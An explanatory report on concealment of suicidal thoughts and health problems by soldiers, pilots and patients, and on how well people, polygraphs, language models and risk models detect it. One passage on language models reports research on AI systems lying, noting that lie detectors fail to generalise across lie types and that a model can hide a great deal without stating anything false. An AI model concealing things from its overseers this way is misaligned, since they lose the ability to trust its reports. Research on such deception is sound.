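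Based on Nevin's odds ratio, about 2% of people without a diagnosis also answered yes. Answering yes raised the chance that someone had a recent diagnosis from 4.2% to about 49%, while answering no lowered it only to about 2.2%. Even a correct warning did not always lead to action. Nevin found 210 people in the wider group who had deployed even though a health care provider had marked them "not deployable" on their most recent form.

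### Pilots and the medical certificate

The co-pilot who caused the Germanwings crash in 2015 had been severely depressed for weeks and had not told the airline. Airline pilots must renew a medical certificate every year, and under European guidance anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending it. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union, in which 28.3% said they kept psychological symptoms from their medical examiner for fear of losing the certificate.

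That average greatly understates the problem, because most of the pilots showed no sign of depression. Among those who answered the question, 30% of the 826 with no sign of depression said they had withheld symptoms, compared with 60% of the 97 with a borderline score and 78% of the 49 with a high score. The examiner's questions are meant to find pilots in this last group. The survey was voluntary and measured depression by questionnaire, so the exact figures may not apply to all pilots, but the pattern was similar for anxiety.

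The neurologist William Hoffman has studied the same behaviour in the United States. Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* reports that in one of his surveys, 26.8% of pilots admitted misrepresenting or withholding health information and 7% had not reported a prescription medication. In *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, 42.5% of 264 military pilots had withheld information at a medical screening, and about a third had flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should evaluate. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the answers were anonymous and nobody can verify them. Pilots with a grievance about medical rules may also have been keener to respond.

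Pilots also hide physical illness, so shame about mental illness can't be the only reason they conceal things. Hoffman, Aden and Luster surveyed 661 pilots in late 2021 for *Aviator Occupational Behavior Surrounding COVID-19 Infection and Vaccination in the United States* (2022). Only 20.5% of those who had been infected with COVID-19 had told a medical examiner or flight surgeon. Some may have thought a mild infection not worth mentioning, but half of the pilots who had not been infected said they would be unlikely to report an infection.

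Some pilots may also fail to recognise that anything is wrong. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. A pilot who believes he is fine isn't concealing anything, so a guarantee about his licence would not change his answer.

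### Asking, and asking differently

The simplest way to get more disclosures is to ask. About a third of the young Australians who had not told their professional said one reason was that the professional hadn't asked, and 54% of the whole sample said they would be more likely to disclose if the professional did. Many clinicians avoid the subject because it makes them uncomfortable. McGillivray and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide does not cause harm or increase the risk.

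Better wording could help people who don't recognise themselves in the question. Richards and colleagues recommend asking directly about suicidal thoughts and plans, instead of relying on one item in a depression questionnaire. Direct questions would not have helped the man who never felt suicidal in advance but would have admitted to being overwhelmed. Asking about feeling overwhelmed would have identified him, along with a great many people who are in no danger, so it would increase sensitivity but greatly reduce specificity.

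Careful wording is less effective with people who have decided to hide something. Structured questionnaires had no clear advantage over ordinary assessments in McHugh's meta-analysis. In Nevin's study, service members answered a plain question about the past year, but half of those with a diagnosis didn't report any care.

### Trust and confidentiality

Patients often ask for a more collaborative assessment, in which the clinician listens, explains the options and works out with them what to do next. Many of the people Richards and colleagues interviewed wanted someone to listen without judging or overreacting. One thought it would be easier to talk openly with a counsellor of a similar ethnic background.

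In the Australian survey, young people who had disclosed rated their relationship with the therapist at 83 on average, compared with 74 for those who had not, on a scale from 19 to 114. After adjusting for other factors, McGillivray and colleagues found that each extra point was associated with 4% higher odds of having disclosed, so a nine-point difference would correspond to about 42% higher odds. This is a moderate association. A good relationship may encourage people to disclose, but a disclosure that goes well may also improve the relationship.

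Confidentiality was the most common request, and two thirds of the young Australians said they would be more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if they knew the information would stay private. They were predicting what they would do, and the British experiment gives some reason to doubt such predictions. Fear's team promised confidentiality to everyone, but personnel who had to give their names reported probable PTSD about a third as often as those who answered anonymously. A promise of confidentiality evidently doesn't reassure people as much as anonymity does.

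Clinicians also can't promise complete confidentiality. In Australia, the United States and Britain, psychologists generally have no legal duty to report suicidal thoughts unless there is an immediate, specific danger that they can avert only by telling someone. Explaining this could reassure the many patients whose thoughts fall well short of that threshold. But a patient who plans to act tonight would learn that their fear of exposure was justified. Clear rules may therefore encourage more patients to disclose milder suicidal thoughts while doing little in the most urgent cases.

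### Answering a machine

The evidence that people disclose more to a screen than to a person is weaker than one might expect. Hallford's meta-analysis found higher disclosure online, but it compared separate studies of different people. The adolescents in Shin's study were no more open on a form than in an interview. In 2006, Psychiatric News quoted one person who thought that military personnel were more candid when they screened themselves online, but that was an impression, not an experimental finding.

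A form or a screen can spare someone the embarrassment of saying the words aloud, but it doesn't change what happens after they disclose. The American soldiers answered both sets of questions in writing, and they reported suicidal thoughts about four times as often when nobody could trace the answers to them. For the same reason, a chatbot user who expects the company to alert the police may be no more candid with the chatbot than with a doctor.

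### Changing what happens after a yes

Anonymity is the condition that most clearly raised reporting in the military studies, but it prevents anyone from helping the individual. Among 1,000 soldiers like those in Warner's study, the routine form would identify 12 with suicidal thoughts. The anonymous survey would show that at least 47 had them, but not which soldiers they were.

An organisation that wants to help individuals has to collect names, so its main remaining option is to make the consequences of a truthful answer easier to accept. A milder response can help more people overall even if it is less effective for each person. Suppose, hypothetically, that a strict response helps 80% of the people it reaches, but only 12 of the 47 soldiers disclose. It would help about 10 people. If a milder response helped only 40% but persuaded 30 soldiers to disclose, it would help 12. If only 20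 disclosed, it would help eight, and the strict response would be better. The choice depends on how many more people would disclose, which an organisation can seldom know beforehand.

Some patients in the study by Richards and colleagues wanted a milder response, with hospital as a last resort. One was still paying for the ambulances that had taken them to involuntary admissions, and another compared being in hospital to being in jail. But many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants would have been fully comfortable only if some of the safety procedures were dropped, and a monitor that drops all of them can't protect anyone.

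The Army has tried changing how soldiers reach care. An earlier study by Warner found that more soldiers engaged with treatment when a mental health professional saw them immediately after screening than when they were referred for a later appointment elsewhere. Ritchie told Psychiatric News that mental health care should take place in ordinary clinics, because sitting in a separate waiting room reveals a soldier's diagnosis to everyone who passes. Warner's result concerns soldiers whom the screening had already identified, so it doesn't show that immediate appointments would lead more soldiers to answer honestly.

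The obvious way to make pilots more candid would be to protect their careers. In the French survey, 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. Of the 44 pilots with high depression scores who answered, 37 said the same. Some pilots are not safe to fly, so no regulator could responsibly give everyone that guarantee, but regulators could make the loss of a certificate rarer, shorter or less costly.

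In September 2026, the US Senate unanimously approved a bill to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to seek mental health care, according to KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*. The Senate also passed a bill requiring clearer guidance on which medications they may take. Both bills still needed House approval. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American pilots, already encourages them to seek help early and tells them that most mental health conditions, if treated, don't disqualify them from flying. But a pilot who changes the dose of an antidepressant can still be grounded for three months.

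## Can people or machines tell when someone is lying?

Laws and workplaces change slowly, and some people will hide things however gently others respond. If a doctor, an interviewer or a program could recognise a false "no", monitoring would depend much less on the cooperation of the person being monitored. In the formula for overall sensitivity, lie detection is an attempt to raise h, the share of hidden cases that a monitor catches.

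People are poor at telling when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged, without special training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements that lasted just under a minute, half of them lies. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, while guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

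Suppose that 1,000 patients at a clinic say they have no suicidal thoughts, and 50 of them are lying. A clinician of average accuracy would disbelieve about 24 of the 50 liars and about 370 of the 950 honest patients. Only 6% of the disbelieved patients would be lying, barely more than the 5% of all patients who are.

Experience doesn't seem to help much in detecting lies. In 20 comparisons, people the researchers counted as experts, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, did no better than ordinary people at judging the same statements. Across the whole literature, the experts were somewhat more suspicious, but suspicion mostly replaces one kind of error with another. In studies where participants caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

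Seeing the speaker makes little difference to how well people detect lies. People who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance, while those who only listened were right 53% of the time. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who could hear the speaker. A company that can only read its users' messages is therefore probably not much worse at detecting lies than a doctor in the same room, though neither is good at it.

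### Why lies are hard to spot

People show few signs when they lie. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed research on 158 behaviours that might give liars away. Most had no link to lying, and the other links were generally weak. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show that publication bias and small studies could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. Even if these cues were useless for spotting lies, slight publication bias would be enough to produce results much like the published ones.

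People seem to struggle to detect lies mainly because the signs are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared these two explanations. People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, but if mistaken beliefs were the main problem, people with more accurate beliefs should do much better. In *I Told You So!* (2026), a replication of an earlier experiment, people who knew more about the verbal signs of lying rated truthful statements as slightly more credible, but were no better at identifying lies. A 2014 analysis by Hartwig and Bond also found that the signs are limited, with even the best combination of known cues giving no more than about 70% accuracy.

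Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars give so little away because most of them find their own lies easy to excuse, though people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed. One woman in the study by Richards and colleagues hid her suicidal thoughts so that her clinicians would feel they were helping. She may have felt considerate, in which case a clinician watching for guilt would have seen none.

People also tend to believe what they hear. Timothy Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that people start conversations assuming honesty, and usually don't consider that they might be hearing a lie until something makes them suspicious. Levine regards this as sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without the assumption, though it means that an occasional liar is believed. Levine also thinks that paying attention to a speaker's manner makes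 people worse at catching lies, because some honest people seem deceptive and some liars seem sincere.

This habit of believing people is more sensible than it looks in experiments, because experiments contain so many lies. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half of the statements were false. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined their data from the perspective of Levine's theory, and this even split was one of its concerns. If only one statement in ten is a lie, a person who believes everything will be right 90% of the time. That is a good record in conversation, but a monitor that believed everything would be useless because it would catch no lies.

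Experimenters also tell participants to look out for lies. A nurse working through a routine questionnaire gets no such warning, so the 47% detection rate may well be too high for ordinary clinics. Bond and DePaulo similarly note that in daily life people accept much of what they hear without reflection.

### Interviews that make lying harder

Some researchers accept that liars give little away in ordinary conversation, so they try to change how people are interviewed. The psychologist Aldert Vrij is the best-known advocate of this "cognitive approach". It assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so an interviewer can make the difference easier to see by making the task harder, for example by asking for a story in reverse order. The interviewer can also encourage people to say more, or ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for.

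Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of these techniques, including 14 that compared them directly with standard interviews. Accuracy was 67% for truths and 67% for lies, against 57% and 47% with the standard approach. At those higher rates, the clinician would catch about 34 of the 50 liars among the 1,000 patients but disbelieve about 314 honest patients. About one suspicion in ten would be correct, which is better than with standard interviews but too few to justify admitting anyone to hospital.

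Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. Vrij and colleagues reported overall accuracy of 71%, higher than their figure for either truths or lies, presumably because different studies contributed to each number. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) objected in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* that the analysis had mixed human observers' judgments with the results of statistical classification. They also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. When they reanalysed the studies, the improvement was much smaller.

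*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) looked only at people's judgments. Average accuracy was 60%, but it fell to 55% after correction for bias, with a confidence interval that included chance. Observers without guidance scored 52%, while those who knew which cues to focus on scored 76%. Knowing the cues may help only after an interview has drawn some out, which would explain why it did so little in *I Told You So!*. Mac Giolla and Luke are optimistic, but cautious because the results varied widely, there were signs of publication bias, and few researchers had studied what happens when liars try to counter the method.

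Two other techniques depend more on facts than on mental effort. One is the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer withholds a piece of evidence, such as camera footage of a suspect near a crime scene, and asks the suspect to describe the day. Liars tend to avoid placing themselves at the scene, so their accounts contradict the evidence more often than truthful people's do. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, an interviewer with several pieces of evidence does better by revealing them gradually.

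The other technique, the verifiability approach, counts details that someone could check, such as a card payment or a named companion. In *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), which combined 26 results, truth-tellers included more of these details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations on average. If the counts follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would sort about 60% of statements correctly. The difference was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as anyone hiding something serious does.

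Researchers in this field also have difficulty checking one another's work, because someone has to decide what counts as a cue in each transcript. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) examined 30 publications on a cue called "complications" and concluded that journals must at least require researchers to publish their rules for coding statements.

Even if the methods work, they suit a suspect with an alibi better than a patient. A patient who says "no, I haven't thought about suicide" has given no account of events to compare with evidence and no details to verify. Trying to catch patients in a lie could also damage the trust that seems to go with disclosure. Clinicians could safely borrow the idea of encouraging people to say more, though the main benefit would be giving patients another chance to be honest.

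### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in heart rate, while someone answers questions. An examiner then compares the reactions to different questions to infer whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviews the evidence on using polygraphs to screen employees, explains the main ways of making this comparison.

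The comparison-question test starts with an interview, often lasting between half an hour and two hours, in which the examiner discusses the test and the issues it will cover. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks two kinds of question. In a burglary case, the relevant question might be "Did you break into the house?" and the comparison question "Have you ever stolen anything?" The examiner conducts the interview so that innocent people will say no to the comparison question, although most of them are lying. In another version, the examiner tells them to lie. An innocent person should react more strongly to the comparison question, and the burglar to the question about the house. In many versions, the examiner scores the reactions on a seven-point scale, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold.

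The test therefore measures which question provokes the stronger reaction, and the examiner infers deception from that. But the relevant question can alarm an honest person too, especially one who expects not to be believed. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others believe guilty, may react in the way the theory predicts for liars.

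The concealed information test checks whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime. Suppose a burglar climbed in through a bathroom window and the police have kept this quiet. The examiner asks the suspect whether they used the front door, the back door, the garage, the cellar or the bathroom window, and the suspect says no each time. Someone who knows how the burglar got in should react most strongly to the window. An innocent person has a one in five chance of doing so by luck, and a one in 3,125 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer on all of five separate questions of this kind.

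Nervousness should matter less in this test, because an anxious innocent person has no reason to be more anxious about the window than the cellar. But investigators must already know secret details of a particular event. An agency looking for unknown spies has no such details, and neither does a doctor asking about private thoughts. Implicit tests of suicide risk are also meant to detect a reaction instead of relying on an answer.

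In laboratories, polygraphs do much better than unaided judges. Across 52 sets of laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86, meaning a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 86% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's results imply a figure of about 57% for unaided judges. The National Research Council thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in real use. Most of the research used mock crimes, where little happened to anyone who failed, and screening questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information?" can be so vague that even the person answering is unsure of the truth. Examinees can also deliberately affect the results.

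The review then calculated the results, at two thresholds, for a hypothetical agency that tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

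At the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, a positive predictive value of 0.5%. The second threshold gives a more manageable list of 41 people, two of them spies, but the other eight spies pass and keep their access. At this setting, the test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them.

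Doctors face similar numbers when they screen for rare diseases, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such test to follow a polygraph, and concluded that federal agencies were not justified in relying on polygraphs to screen employees. It thought polygraphs might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. Examiners sometimes encourage that belief with a demonstration in which the examinee picks a playing card and then denies having picked it. The same belief could do harm in a clinic, where a patient who expects a machine to expose them has good reason to stay away.

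### Language models and trained classifiers

Judging a statement with a language model costs little money, so a company could in principle check every conversation for lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested this idea in 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The model took on different personas and judged whether people were telling the truth. Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, reports that the experiments used more than 19,000 of these simulated participants. The researchers varied the length and type of statement, the medium and the share of lies. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about people's feelings towards their friends.

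Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It caught most of the lies because it labeled most statements as lies. Among the 1,000 patients, it would flag about 43 of the 50 liars and about 765 honest people. Only about 5% of the people it flagged would be lying, almost the same share as if they had been picked at random.

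Other models are too trusting. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 were good at recognizing truths but poor at detecting lies. The paper links this pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less likely to believe statements than other models were, but more likely to than humans. Operators therefore can't tell whether a model will be too suspicious or too trusting without testing it on their own kind of conversation.

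Companies have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, which may do better. Still, no model can detect a cue that a statement doesn't contain. A stronger model has more to gain from context. If a user describes a plan one week and writes "I'm fine" the next, a model with access to both messages can detect the contradiction without having to infer the user's sincerity from two words.

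Developers can also train a classifier on examples of lies and truths. These classifiers can detect fake reviews and spam, and they do better than chance on some other written lies. But people may not act on the results. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a system less the higher its confidence that someone was lying, and this distrust made the final decision less accurate. A human reviewer could dismiss a correct flag for the same reason.

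Programs that analyse video have weaker evidence to work with, since human judges learned almost nothing from silent video. A program might notice movements that people miss, but in 2003 the National Research Council found that no technique based on faces, voices or brain activity had yet outperformed the polygraph, which was too inaccurate for screening.

A trained classifier may also fail on lies unlike those in its training data. Recent evidence comes from research on detecting lies told by AI models. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites Liars' Bench, a 2025 study by Kretschmar and colleagues, in which detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. This finding may not apply to human lies, but there is no obvious reason why a program that has learned to spot fake reviews should recognise a false denial of suicidal thoughts.

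The post also points out that a lie detector can score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. People can do this too. A patient who is never asked about suicidal thoughts can hide them without lying, so even a perfect lie detector would miss them.

### From the laboratory to a frightened patient

In many of these experiments, people lied to strangers because a researcher had told them to. More than half of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis judged speakers who had no particular incentive to be believed. A patient who expects to be handcuffed and hospitalized has far more at stake.

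Bond and DePaulo found little sign, in comparisons between studies, that high stakes make lies easier to spot. Accuracy in judging high-stakes lies, which researchers have studied in murderers and in criminal interrogations, generally stays within a few points of 50%. Experiments that varied the speaker's motivation did find slightly better detection when speakers had a stronger incentive to be believed. But motivated speakers also seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 53% of their statements, compared with 57% of those by speakers without a special incentive. An honest patient who is afraid of being sent to hospital may therefore look like a liar. Depression could add to the problem, since exhaustion and trouble concentrating may give the impression of incompetence that people associate with lying.

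Practice probably helps a patient who is hiding something. In controlled experiments, judges were somewhat less accurate with prepared statements than with unprepared ones. A patient who has told family and colleagues for months that everything is fine has had plenty of practice, and the lie can be as short as one word.

A clinician has some advantages over a participant in an experiment. Judges with some previous exposure to the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those with none. A family doctor may have known a patient for years. But Bond and DePaulo also found signs that people are more inclined to believe familiar speakers, which could cancel some of the gain.

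Lie detection also misses people at risk who aren't lying, such as those whose crisis hasn't started or who have forgotten mild thoughts. Even a perfect lie detector would pass them, and a clinic that trusted it might be less careful with them.

There is little direct evidence on how well clinicians recognise hidden suicidal thoughts. Psychiatrists were among the experts who did no better than ordinary people at judging lies. But Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which people judged others' feelings, even feelings the speaker was trying to hide, so their 54% figure doesn't show how often psychiatrists notice concealed despair. McHugh and colleagues' results for clinicians' ordinary assessments don't show this either, because those assessments included whatever the patients chose to say.

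Records of people who died by suicide can't show how often clinicians recognize a false denial of suicidal thoughts. A clinician who recognizes one may act on it and prevent the death, and because the records leave out those successes, they make clinicians look worse at this than they are. To measure the skill, researchers would need to have clinicians judge recorded interviews with patients who denied suicidal thoughts, and they would need independent evidence of which patients were hiding them.

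Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. In research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people reported that they had usually discovered lies through physical evidence or a third party, often weeks or months after the lie was told. A clinician who doubts a patient's "no" can check earlier records or, where the rules allow, speak to a relative. A suicidal crisis may last only a few hours, so this information is most useful if someone has collected it beforehand.

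## Can suicide risk be detected without asking?

A patient's symptoms, medical history, reaction times, brain activity or phone data might reveal a suicide risk that the patient won't mention. None of these sources requires the patient to admit to suicidal thoughts, but most require some other kind of cooperation. Researchers usually rate such methods by the area under the curve (AUC), which the National Research Council also used for polygraphs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

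### Signs that a clinician can see

People who hide suicidal thoughts apparently don't hide all their other distress. In Berman's study of 157 patients who died by suicide, two thirds had denied suicidal ideation when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied it died within two days. The charts of patients who denied it looked much like the charts of those who acknowledged it. For most of the 157, clinicians had noted anxiety or agitation, poor sleep, withdrawal from other people, and trouble with relationships, work or money. Most also had a known history of suicidal thoughts or attempts.

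But everyone in the study died, so it shows only that these signs are common among people who die by suicide. Many psychiatric patients who are not at risk of suicide also sleep badly and worry about money. Without a comparison group of survivors, nobody can work out how often the signs also appear in patients who don't die by suicide. The charts also depend partly on patients' candour, since clinicians usually learn about sleepless nights or debts from them.

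The psychiatrist Igor Galynker and colleagues have tried to turn signs like these into a diagnosis, the suicide crisis syndrome. Under the criteria proposed in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* (Galynker, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the patient must have an overwhelming, urgent feeling of being trapped in an unbearable situation, and at least one symptom from each of four groups: disturbed emotions, such as extreme anxiety; loss of control over thoughts, such as constant rumination; overarousal, such as agitation or insomnia; and sudden social withdrawal. Suicidal ideation is deliberately not among the criteria. Evasive communication with people close to the patient is a symptom of withdrawal, so hiding things can count towards the diagnosis. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* describes a rival proposal for a similar state, with suicidal intent as a key feature.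 That proposal would presumably miss more people who conceal their intent.

In *Suicide Risk Assessment in Patients Denying Suicidal Intent* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Galynker says the acute state lasts about a week at most, but that the stage before it lasts about three months. That would leave time to help someone who never mentions suicide.

The syndrome seems to predict suicidal behaviour. Melzer (2024), a systematic review also called *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, covered 21 studies, mostly of high-risk psychiatric patients in the United States. It found that the syndrome was a better short-term predictor than suicidal ideation alone, though precise prediction remained difficult. Galynker and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study of 35,703 adults, in which people who met an approximation of the criteria had about five times the odds of dying by suicide.

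It would still be a poor way to screen the public. In an international survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, 14.1% of American respondents scored above the cut-off. If that rate held for all of the roughly 260 million American adults, about 37 million would score above it. Even if all 49,499 Americans who died by suicide in 2022 had been in that group, they would have made up only about one in 740 of its members.

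The results from hospitals are harder to interpret. NorthShore, a hospital group in Illinois, began using a short version of the checklist in 2019 after a rise in suicides. Three discharged patients had died by suicide before the change, and none did in the 18 months after it. Numbers this small can fall to zero by chance, particularly after an unusually bad period. The diagnosis also matched 86.9% of decisions to admit or discharge patients who were not psychotic. But staff may have based those decisions on the diagnosis, so the match doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

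Clinicians assess the syndrome with a questionnaire or a short interview. They can observe agitation, but they will rarely know that a patient feels trapped, which the diagnosis requires, unless the patient tells them. A patient who insists that everything is fine may therefore escape this diagnosis too. Galynker and colleagues, who developed the syndrome and want psychiatry's main diagnostic manual to include it, argue that the checklist works whether or not patients conceal suicidal ideation. The supporting study of 243 inpatients compared the checklist with a questionnaire and with recent suicidal behaviour, but did not directly test it on patients who were concealing ideation.

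### Health records

A hospital can estimate a patient's suicide risk without asking anything new by running a model on records it already holds. The model calculates a risk score from diagnoses, earlier visits and treatment. According to *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, the strongest predictors include earlier suicide attempts, psychiatric hospital stays, and diagnoses of major depression or borderline personality disorder.

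Single risk factors predict suicide only slightly better than chance, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Suicide Crisis Inventory (SCI‐2) in Germany*. *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of a widely used rating scale and found that even past suicidal behaviour, one of the best-known risk factors, only tripled the odds of a later non-fatal attempt. Machine learning can combine many weak predictors. A meta-analysis of 54 machine-learning models from 35 studies found a pooled AUC of 0.86, with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 87%.

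Suppose a hospital applies a model with those figures to 10,000 people who have just left psychiatric care, 50 of whom will die by suicide within a year. The model would flag 33 of those 50 and 1,294 of the other 9,950, so about one in 40 of the people flagged would die by suicide within the year.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the study design. The review concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk scales, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

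The table uses the base rates Spittal and colleagues give for different groups. It assumes a model whose flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by ten, slightly better than the averages they found.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
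| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The flags are most reliable for patients who have recently self-harmed, but the hospital already knows about the self-harm. Spittal and colleagues recommend that all such patients get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that can be changed, and proven aftercare. Because everyone would get this care, the score is unnecessary.

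Some published results look much better because of how researchers chose the participants. In one Turkish study in the review, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and 83.5% of the model's flags were correct. In the general population, where the base rate for self-harm is 1.5%, only about 9% of flags would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

AUCs are also easy to misread. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, which plans a trial of a records model on people in custody, cites accuracy estimates from the high 0.80s to the low 0.90s and takes them to mean that predictions are right nearly 90% of the time. If these are AUCs, as is usual in this field, they measure how well a model ranks people by risk, not how often its warnings are correct. In *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, about 34 in 35 predictions of suicide were likely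 to be false alarms.

Records also contain much less about people who avoid doctors or tell them little. Several of the models Spittal and colleagues reviewed covered only patients with at least three hospital visits, or at least one mental health appointment. A pilot who has hidden symptoms from every medical examiner may have an almost blank psychiatric record, and a model could easily score that pilot as low risk.

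Asking patients still improves on predictions made from their records alone. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, a study of 120,398 patient encounters, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) found that a screening interview combined with a model based on patient records predicted suicide attempts better than either alone.

### Reaction times

An implicit association test measures how strongly people connect two ideas by timing how quickly they sort words. In the version for suicide risk, people sort words such as "alive", "deceased", "myself" and "they" on a computer. In one round, they group words about death with words about themselves, and in another, they group words about life with words about themselves. People who are faster in the death round score above zero, which researchers take to mean that they associate themselves more with death than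 with life.

Nock, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the Suicidal Mind*, gave the test to 157 adults in a psychiatric emergency department. The 43 who had attempted suicide in the past week associated themselves with death more strongly than the others did. The researchers then used telephone interviews and hospital records to follow the 91 patients who had ever attempted suicide, and 14 of them made another attempt within six months. The test had flagged 7 of those 14 patients and 15 of the other 77, for a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 81%. Because only 14 patients made another attempt, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

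Clinicians' estimates of each patient's risk did not predict these attempts, but patients' own estimates did. The implicit test improved the prediction further, which suggests that it measured something the patients hadn't reported.

A French team repeated the study with 165 patients. *Forecasting a Fatal Decision* reports that the test again predicted later attempts and classified 85% of patients correctly, but did not distinguish patients who had just attempted suicide from the rest. The 85% is hard to judge without knowing how many patients later made an attempt. In Nock and colleagues' follow-up group, predicting that no one would attempt suicide would also have been right for 85% of patients, while the implicit test was right for 76%.

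Sohn, McMorris and colleagues (2021), in *The death-implicit association test and suicide attempts*, combined six studies with 781 participants and found that a score above zero was associated with roughly triple the odds of an attempt within six months, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to six times the odds. They advised against basing any decision on the test alone. In *Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth* (2026), young people who had attempted suicide showed stronger implicit associations with suicide at the start of the study, but of the neurocognitive tasks the researchers tried, only a test of motor speed predicted later attempts. This result needs repeating, because when many tasks are tried, one may predict attempts by chance.

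People don't have to say anything about suicide to take an implicit test, but they do have to sit at a computer and follow instructions. Nock and colleagues started with 198 patients, but 28 left the department before finishing and 12 were too drowsy or unwell to take part properly. Some of the patients in the worst condition therefore couldn't be tested.

### A retracted brain-scan study

In 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues published a study that seemed to show that brain scans could identify suicidal people. They scanned 79 young adults while they thought about words such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". The main analysis compared 17 people who had reported suicidal thoughts with 17 who had not. The researchers trained a program on 33 of these people, had it predict which group the remaining person belonged to, and repeated this with each person left out in turn. The predictions were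 right 91% of the time.

Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023) describes the doubts reviewers raised before publication. The main analysis excluded 45 of the 79 participants because, the researchers said, their scans were noisy. One reviewer called the remaining sample "cherry-picked", and another wanted a test on new people. The journal rejected the paper in July 2017 and published it in October without that test. The published paper did report 87% accuracy for 21 of the excluded participants.

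The flaw was in how the researchers chose which features of the scans to use. A scan contains a huge number of measurements, and with only 34 people, some measurements will separate the two groups by luck. If researchers use everyone's data to pick the measurements that separate the groups best, the person left out of the training has already influenced the program that will classify them. Verstynen (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, reanalysed the data with Konrad Kording and presented the study as an example of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its own dataset.

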